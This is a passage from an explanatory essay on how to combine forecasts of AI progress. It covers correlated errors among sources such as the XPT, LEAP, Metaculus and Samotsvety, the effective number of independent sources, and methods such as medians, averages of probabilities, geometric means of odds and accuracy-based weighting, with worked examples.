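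Forecasters for different sources can also belong to the same community. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results, one reader pointed out that Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Wildeford had stood out in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, and that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The same reader warned that the sample was small and confounded by community ties. If the three formed their opinions of AI risk from the same arguments and acquaintances, their agreement is much weaker evidence for the higher estimates than three independent judgements would be.

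### Shared evidence

Forecasters who have never met will make the same mistake if they rely on the same wrong number. LEAP's outdated baseline for AI-assisted work probably lowered the forecasts of its experts, superforecasters and public respondents. Enlarging a panel reduces errors caused by shared members, but it would not have reduced this one, because the new recruits would have seen the same baseline.

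Different sources also rely on the same measurements. Both AI Digest and LEAP asked about FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI runs. If FrontierMath turned out to be easier for AI than its designers intended, both surveys' forecasts would be too low. Epoch AI staff also sit on LEAP's panel, and Epoch AI co-wrote its review of the AI Digest survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. LEAP takes some of its questions from prediction platforms, so a badly worded question can spread from one source to another.

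Forecasters who look at different charts can still make correlated forecasts. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, treat each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, plus random error. In their model, experts agree mainly because the pieces of evidence are correlated. Suppose one forecaster follows only a coding benchmark, another follows only a mathematics benchmark, and the two benchmarks' scores have a correlation of 0.8. If each forecast simply tracks its benchmark, the forecasts will also have a correlation of 0.8, even though the forecasters share no data. AI Digest's survey showed that AI benchmarks do tend to rise together.

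In the model, by contrast, random error makes experts' opinions less alike. A low correlation between two sources is therefore not always a good sign, since it can mean that people answered one of the questionnaires carelessly.

### Copying a published forecast

The XPT's teams had to write down their reasons, which show what they had read. Hadshar quotes one team that cited Metaculus' date for AGI, AI Impacts' survey of researchers, Cotra's forecast and one by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The team wrote that, without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question at length.

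Those four forecasts were not independent. Karnofsky's estimate summarized several approaches, including expert opinion and Cotra's model, so a team that gave weight to both Cotra and Karnofsky counted Cotra's model twice. Cotra later contributed directly to a third source by responding to AI Digest's survey.

Copying can improve a forecaster's own score and still leave readers worse off. Suppose two forecasters make unrelated errors, each with an expected squared error of 1. The second then reads the first one's forecast and moves halfway towards it:

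| | No copying | Second forecaster moves halfway |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster's expected squared error | 1 | 1 |
| Second forecaster's expected squared error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected squared error of their average | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Correlation of their errors | 0 | 0.71 |

The second forecaster has halved the expected error by averaging their own estimate with the first forecast, so anyone who wants a good score has a reason to do the same. But a reader who then averages the two published forecasts gives the first forecaster's error three times as much weight as the second forecaster's own error. The reader would do better to use only the second forecast, which already includes the first.

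Steinhardt's two-point move towards the Metaculus crowd on MATH was a mild case of this. The XPT participant who took Steinhardt's first contest as a warning was instead learning from an outcome. That probably improved the XPT's forecasts, but it also means that the earlier contest influenced its forecasts on MATH.

LEAP's panellists can also compare their forecasts with other people's when the institute publishes a report, according to Murphy and colleagues. The institute published the first results in November 2025, between the two times it asked about AI's importance in 2040. The gap between superforecasters' and experts' answers halved over that period. Both groups may have responded to the same news, but some superforecasters may also have moved towards the experts after seeing their answers.

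People who read a forecast do not always adopt it. The XPT team that suggested deferring to Metaculus also thought Metaculus forecasters underestimated how hard it would be to build one system with several abilities.

### Forecasting bots

AI forecasting systems make all three kinds of overlap more likely. They can compete in several places at once. A bot called cassi was fourth in Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament when de Neufville wrote about it in August. It presumably comes from Cassi AI, whose system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench a month earlier. Bots can also use public community predictions and market prices in their own forecasts, and a bot that used Metaculus' predictions would agree with Metaculus partly for that reason.

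Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, but AI still influences it through human forecasters. De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If hundreds of them consult the same few language models, a mistake in one model can affect the community prediction, a panel's median and a rival bot's forecast without anyone copying anyone else. He notes that AI systems can't read certain web pages, are sometimes overconfident and occasionally misapply the rules of probability.

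Bots can also make forecasts more independent by finding evidence people would not have looked for. Preseen, the company de Neufville works with, came third in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament. Its agent read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Bots probably add the most on narrow questions like these, where few people would do the research. On AGI dates, a bot would mostly find the same charts and forecasts everybody else has read.

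### The effective number of sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much overlap costs. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, that number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation of their errors.

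The formula comes from comparing two averages. If each source's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the error of the average has variance

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent sources would have an error variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. With five sources and r = 0.6, m is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources | Upper limit |
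|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

If the sources' errors have a pairwise correlation of r, the sources are together worth at most 1/r independent ones, however many there are. At r = 0.6, even a thousand sources would be worth fewer than two independent ones. A new source therefore helps most if its errors differ from those of the others, even if it is no more accurate.

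Forecasters within a group aren't fully independent either. During the XPT, the standard deviation of superforecasters' answers on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists fell by 42%. Whether they had learned from one another or conformed, the roughly 30 who answered at the end gave fewer than 30 independent opinions.

The formula assumes that every source is equally accurate and every pair equally correlated. Neither is true here. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have far more in common with each other than with ESPAI's respondents. Clemen and Winkler paid special attention to errors that follow a joint normal distribution, which suits benchmark scores better than AGI dates, with their long tail of late years. The formula also assumes that errors average to zero over many questions. If every source tends to underestimate the speed of progress, combining them will not remove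 that bias, whatever r is.

The hardest part is finding r. Broomell and Budescu list correlations from other fields, including 0.60 among 13 *Time* magazine staff who forecast the magazine's annual page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between people's judgements, while the formula above uses correlations between their errors. Two excellent weather forecasters will give almost the same temperature every day because both are almost right, but their small errors may be unrelated.

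No one seems to have measured the correlation for the AI sources, so 0.6 is only an illustration. Metaculus and Hypermind both forecast MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, but a correlation calculated from two points is always 1 or −1, so two questions are too few. Even 30 unrelated questions with an observed correlation of 0.6 would leave a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.8. Across that interval, five sources would be worth between 1.2 and 2.3 independent ones. The Forecasting Research Institute could start estimating the correlation from the XPT's 38 resolved questions, which both experts and superforecasters answered.

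### The participant who already knew GPT-4's score

Private information can make a source more independent, because it is evidence the others lack. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT knew GPT-4's MMLU score early, and so withdrew from the MMLU question and some others. Meanwhile, one of the XPT's teams cited rumours about GPT-4 among its reasons for expecting AGI soon.

When the participant mentioned this online, readers disagreed about whether the decision was right. One argued that forecasting contests should encourage insiders to take part, because the purpose is to get accurate predictions. Another replied that the person harmed by insider trading is whoever shared the secret. On this view, OpenAI's employees and early testers owe it confidentiality, and they can breach it by making a forecast just as they can by leaking a document.

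The second reader's argument is stronger when someone has promised to keep a secret, and the withdrawal probably reduced accuracy only slightly. In a group of 30 forecasters, one additional answer moves the median by at most half a place in the ranking of answers, however well informed it is. An insider in a prediction market can have more influence by trading until the price changes. In the XPT, the participant could have had a large effect only by persuading teammates, which would have been difficult without hinting at the secret.

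If the same person had forecast in both contests, their knowledge would have made both sources more accurate and moved them closer together. A reader who didn't know the reason could have mistaken that agreement for independent confirmation.

Some members of other panels may also know unpublished results that bear on the questions they are asked. Of LEAP's 76 experts from the AI industry, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Epoch AI staff could be asked to forecast Epoch AI's own benchmark.

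### When overlap is harmless

Overlap matters little where the sources still disagree. XPT teams had read the Metaculus crowd's dates of around 2040 for AGI, yet the superforecasters gave 2060 for an easier target. On existential risk, the two sides in Karger and colleagues' tournament still disagreed after reading each other's arguments. The overlap even makes such disagreements easier to understand, since people who differ after reading the same evidence must be interpreting it differently.

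A large gap between two forecasts does not show that their errors are independent. If superforecasters' dates were always 20 years later than the crowd's, their errors would be perfectly correlated. The XPT's experts and superforecasters gave quite different probabilities for the four AI results that have resolved, but both groups' probabilities were too low on all four.

Overlap between the sources therefore weakens their agreements much more than their disagreements. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave dates of 2050 and 2047 for AGI, but they answered the same question for the same organisers and could read each other's earlier results. The Metaculus crowd and AI Digest's respondents both gave dates around 2030, and both groups are volunteers who follow AI closely. Each pair is probably worth little more than one source, which leaves two main opinions about when AGI will arrive, about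 20 years apart.

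## How should the forecasts be combined?

Combining forecasts means choosing whose forecasts to use and how to turn them into one number. For AGI, the first choice usually matters more. Three forecasts of AGI by 2030, made in 2022 and early 2023, ranged from 1% to 31%, but the common formulas all combine them into a number between 7% and 14%. No formula suits every question, and sometimes it is more useful to give two numbers than one.

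### Whom to rely on

Good Judgment argues for relying on people with proven records. Its *Not So Fast* cites interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, on which it says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. In September 2025 they were 100% sure of a cut, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the market's forecast was also very good, so this one case is little evidence that superforecasters are better.

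*Forecasting Social Science* provides better support. It analyses 53,298 predictions about the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. People who did well on one study tended to do well on others, but expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy. These findings may not apply to AI, which Alexander calls an anomaly because techniques that work in other fields seem to fail there. The XPT's superforecasters also gave all four of its resolved AI results lower probabilities than its AI experts did.

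Those four results are the best argument for relying on AI experts instead. 80,000 Hours doubts AI researchers' exact dates but thinks their disagreement matters. If 30% of experts say a plane will explode and 70% say it won't, it argues, people should act as if there is a serious risk. The comparison assumes that the experts know what AI can already do. Many of ESPAI's 2022 respondents apparently did not, since they thought AI was still years away from winning at poker, which it had already done.

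A third option is to rely on forecasters who follow AI closely, as the staff of Epoch AI mostly did when they rated published forecasts. These forecasters, such as the Metaculus crowd and AI Digest's volunteers, have forecasting practice, knowledge of AI and the best results on benchmarks. But they chose to take part, often because they already thought AI important, and their good record is mostly on technical questions. Nardo, who writes as one of them, warns that the methods behind that record either can't be applied to political change or give the wrong answer.

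Others would rather not rely on opinion. 80,000 Hours prefers to reason from the causes of AI progress, and Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power help predict the future because hardware costs and investment drive them. Simple trend lines have done well so far. In the XPT, individual forecasters did not beat them, and LEAP's experts would have done better on FrontierMath by extending the trend.

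For AGI, however, someone has to decide which trend matters. Epoch AI reviewed five models of when AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive. One estimates when computers could simulate a whole human brain, and gives an 88% chance by 2100. Another estimates what share of the necessary scientific insights people have already had, and gives 15%. Choosing between these models takes as much judgement as choosing between groups of forecasters.

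### Three ways to pool

The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, its AI experts gave 9%, and Samotsvety gave 31%. The XPT groups forecast in October 2022 whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, while Samotsvety forecast in January 2023 whether AI would pass a demanding Turing test. Because the questions differed, the results below show how the methods of combining forecasts behave and are not estimates of when AGI will arrive.

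The median is the middle forecast, 9%. The average of probabilities is (1 + 9 + 31) / 3, or 13.7%. The third method, the *geometric mean of odds*, takes four steps:

1. Convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). This gives 0.0101, 0.0989 and 0.449.
2. Multiply the odds together, which gives 0.000449.
3. Take the cube root, because there are three forecasts. This gives 0.0766.
4. Convert back to a probability, 0.0766 / 1.0766, or 7.1%.

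The methods respond very differently when one forecast changes:

| Method | Original forecasts | Superforecasters at 0.1% instead of 1% | Experts at 3% instead of 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| Average of probabilities | 13.7% | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The last column replaces the median of the five AI experts who answered with the median of the XPT's experts from all fields. This lowers the combined median by two-thirds, because the median of only three forecasts is just the middle one. The median works much better within a large group, where no single answer, however careless or extreme, has much effect on it.

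The average of the three forecasts is correct if exactly one of the groups is right and the reader has no idea which. Each group then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so each forecast gets equal weight. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event a 10% and a 1% chance. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. The lower figure is hard to defend if the expert who said 10% may be the one who is right.

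The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when every forecaster has part of the evidence. It also gives the same answer whether the forecasters update on news before pooling or the reader updates the pooled figure afterwards. Suppose a new result is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't, so everyone should triple their odds. The geometric mean is then 18.7% in either order, but the average is 27.7% if the forecasters update first and 32.2% if the reader updates afterwards. In two large tests on resolved questions, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than either the median or the average.

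When the question is about dates, though, the geometric mean depends on how the years are divided. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 10% in the following decade and 80% later, while another gives 1%, 49% and 50%. Pooling their chances by 2040, 20% and 50%, gives 33%. Pooling the three periods separately, rescaling the results to add up to 100% and adding the first two gives 29%. The arithmetic mean is 35% either way. Anyone who publishes a geometric mean for AGI dates should state how they divided the years.

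### Weighting by past accuracy and correcting for bias

All three methods can give some forecasters more weight than others. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of basing those weights on evidence. The organiser asks each expert the questions of real interest and also some *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. The expert answers each question with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th.

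An expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch between forecasts and outcomes at least as large as the one observed. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by being vague. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, sets the weight to zero if the calibration score is too low, and uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

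Nobody has yet put a good set of seed questions about AI to all the main sources. In the XPT, the four resolved AI results favour the experts over the superforecasters by perhaps 6 to 1, after allowing for the results' common cause. Using that ratio to weight the experts' 9% and the superforecasters' 1% gives 7.9% for AGI by 2030. A ratio of 10 to 1 gives 8.3%, so the exact ratio hardly matters. Samotsvety did not answer the same questions, so there is no comparable weight for its 31%, the forecast that would change the result most. Collecting such evidence also takes a lot of work. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which compares small groups of elite forecasters with larger and less select crowds, notes that finding the elite means working with thousands of people over hundreds of questions.

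A reader can instead correct a group for its past errors. The XPT's AI experts would have had to triple their odds to bring their average probability for the four AI results up to about 50%, and the superforecasters would have had to multiply theirs by about nine. Applied to AGI by 2030, these corrections raise the experts' 9% to 23% and the superforecasters' 1% to nearly 9%. But four related results are far too few to justify a factor of nine, and underestimating progress on a maths benchmark is a different mistake from underestimating how soon a philosopher will say that AGI exists. A smaller correction, used only for similar questions, is easier to defend.

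Some forecasting researchers also recommend *extremising*, which moves a pooled forecast away from 50%. If ten people each have different evidence for rain and each says 70%, someone with all the evidence should be more than 70% sure. One way to extremise is to raise the pooled odds to a power above 1. With a power of 1.5, the 7.1% falls to 2.1%. There is little reason to extremise here because the sources share so much of their evidence, and the change would go in the opposite direction to the correction for underestimating AI.

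### Epoch AI's weights

The most explicit attempt to combine AGI forecasts is Epoch AI's review, which pools the five models separately from five forecasts by people. Staff members rated how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI scaled each person's ratings to add up to 1 and then averaged them across the team:

| Forecast | Weight | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | Median date |
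|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Weighted geometric mean of odds | | 25% | 57% | 2045 |

Samotsvety's figure is 28% rather than 31% because Epoch AI fitted its own curves to the eight members' answers. Epoch combined the models using a weighted average of their probabilities, which suits models whose assumptions can't all be true, and got a median of 2089. Its staff disagreed considerably about the models, with one giving Cotra's a weight of 0.42 and another 0.83.

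The weights are based on opinions about trustworthiness rather than on scoring. The low weight for the AI Impacts survey looks justified, since researchers' 2022 dates for specific tasks were mostly too late. The high weight for Samotsvety is harder to justify from its record on AI, because its MATH forecast for 2026 was far too low. Metaculus has a better record on benchmarks than Samotsvety and probably deserved at least as much weight.

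That change would have made almost no difference, because the two forecasts for 2030 were one percentage point apart. Even equal weights for all five would have given about 21% instead of 25%. The review also left out the XPT's superforecasters, which mattered more. With a fifth of the total weight, their 1% would have reduced the pooled chance by 2030 from 25% to about 14%, or to about 20% with an average of probabilities. Cotra's views also count for more than her assigned weight, because Karnofsky drew on her model. Epoch AI itself warns that the forecasts define AGI differently and that readers should not take the weights too literally.

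### Comparing without pooling

80,000 Hours compares forecasts from five groups but doesn't combine them into one number. The groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2026 (leaders of AI companies), 2027 (Metaculus), about 2029 (Samotsvety), about 2032 (published researchers) and 2047 (the XPT's superforecasters). 80,000 Hours puts "some weight on all the groups" and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts expect it much later.

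That conclusion is vague, but almost any choice of weights would support it. The comparison is less useful to someone deciding whether the chance is, say, 10% or 30%, because it doesn't show how much weight each group received.

Sarma and colleagues argue that too few AGI forecasts have resolved to test anyone's calibration, so governments should use forecasts to build scenarios rather than plan around a single date. Defence planners already work this way when they prepare for a war they consider unlikely. Sarma and colleagues also propose deciding in advance which events would trigger a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of their report, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

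This is sensible advice for a government that can prepare for several futures at once, but the government still needs probabilities to decide how much to spend on each scenario. The report also treats the move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across methods the report considers independent, but those methods share too much evidence for their agreement to add much support.

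### A million forecasts from open platforms

There is far more evidence for shorter-range questions on whether platform forecasts need correcting. Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus in a *PNAS* study. The data covered ten years and 12 subjects, over periods from a few hours to several years. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall, even when only a quarter of a contract's life had passed. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because forecasters got better at telling which events would happen.

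Platforms overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events involving elections. The result for technology seems to contradict the AI benchmark record, where forecasts were usually too low. The likely reason is that many technology questions ask whether a company will launch something by a deadline, and companies are often late, while benchmark questions ask how high a score will go. Lowering every AI forecast to correct for the overestimates on technology would therefore make the benchmark forecasts worse.

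Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, gives another reason to avoid a single correction. Le studied 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, four factors explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration: the subject, the time left before resolution, the combination of those two, and the size of the trade. A correction that works for next month's election may be wrong for a technology question that resolves in two years, and neither study can test forecasts for 2050.

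### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasts from AI systems can now be combined with the rest. These systems have roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench and cost far less. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars for an answer. He estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

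How good a forecasting bot looks depends on which forecasters it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 in which a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also placed 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, but that was below the middle of the group.

Pooling forecasts from many bots does not remove the need to choose good ones. In Metaculus' summer contest, the team of the ten best bots almost tied with the professional forecasters, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind the professionals. A large group can do worse than a small selection from it if most of its members are weak and make similar mistakes.

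A bot's forecasts may also add no new information. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. In a *Financial Times* experiment on interest rates, an AI system did as well as the market, but its written reasons showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Averaging such a system's forecasts with the market's mostly counts the market twice. Good Judgment competes with these systems for clients, but this objection holds whether or not they have reached parity.

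Conditional forecasts, which policymakers care about most, are the least tested. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers he spoke to in November thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a policy would do. For example, accidents involving AI might be more likely in worlds where a government restricts AI training only because governments are more likely to act once accidents have begun. An AI system could forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but not for a machine. The institute is testing whether this works in *Freeciv*,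 a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

AI systems have earned their good forecasting records on questions that resolve within weeks or months. For long-range questions, such as AGI in 2045, those records are no better evidence of accuracy than the superforecasters' records are. AI systems have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. For now, an AI system's forecast of when AGI will arrive deserves little weight of its own, although the systems can help people find evidence and check their calculations.

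### A procedure for each type of question

For *near-term benchmarks*, the combined forecast should start from the latest score and the recent trend, since an out-of-date starting figure has misled several panels. It should then draw on recent forecasts from people who follow AI closely and from AI systems that have not simply copied them. A median works well within each group. Forecasts below the trend need a specific reason, such as a score close to the maximum. The combined forecast should also give high scores more probability than most panels have. For FrontierMath at the end of 2027, averaging the trend with the forecast from LEAP's experts gives 66%, but AI reached 94% more than a year before then.

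*Economic and social effects* need a different mix of people. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now, so the upward correction for benchmarks should not carry over. AI companies' revenue is an exception, because forecasters have underestimated it much as they have underestimated benchmark scores. It often helps to split the question in two. People who follow AI closely can estimate the chance that AI reaches some level of ability, and economists and superforecasters can estimate the effect if it does. Suppose the first group gives that level a 40% chance, and the second gives a large rise in unemployment a 30% chance if AI reaches it and 2% otherwise. The overall chance is then

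0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 13.2%

Forecasts of *AGI dates* should be pooled only if they use nearly the same definition and were made at about the same time. Any that assume AGI will happen should first be converted to forecasts that don't. In 2026 this leaves two figures, which should not be pooled because their definitions differ. LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 under their definition, while the Metaculus crowd gave at least 75% under its own. The average is nearly 50%, but it doesn't apply to either definition. It is better to report both figures, plan for both and name the events that would favour one over the other.

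For *extreme risks*, forecasters' records on benchmark questions are a poor basis for weights, because the main disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes powerful. The average of probabilities is the safest default, since expected harm is proportional to probability and the uncertainty is largely about which group is right. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% have an average of 1.7% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.1%. Both results are too uncertain to justify a decimal place in a policy document. A single tiny estimate can also greatly lower the geometric mean. Adding the college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million would reduce it to 0.016%, while the average would fall only to 1.1%.
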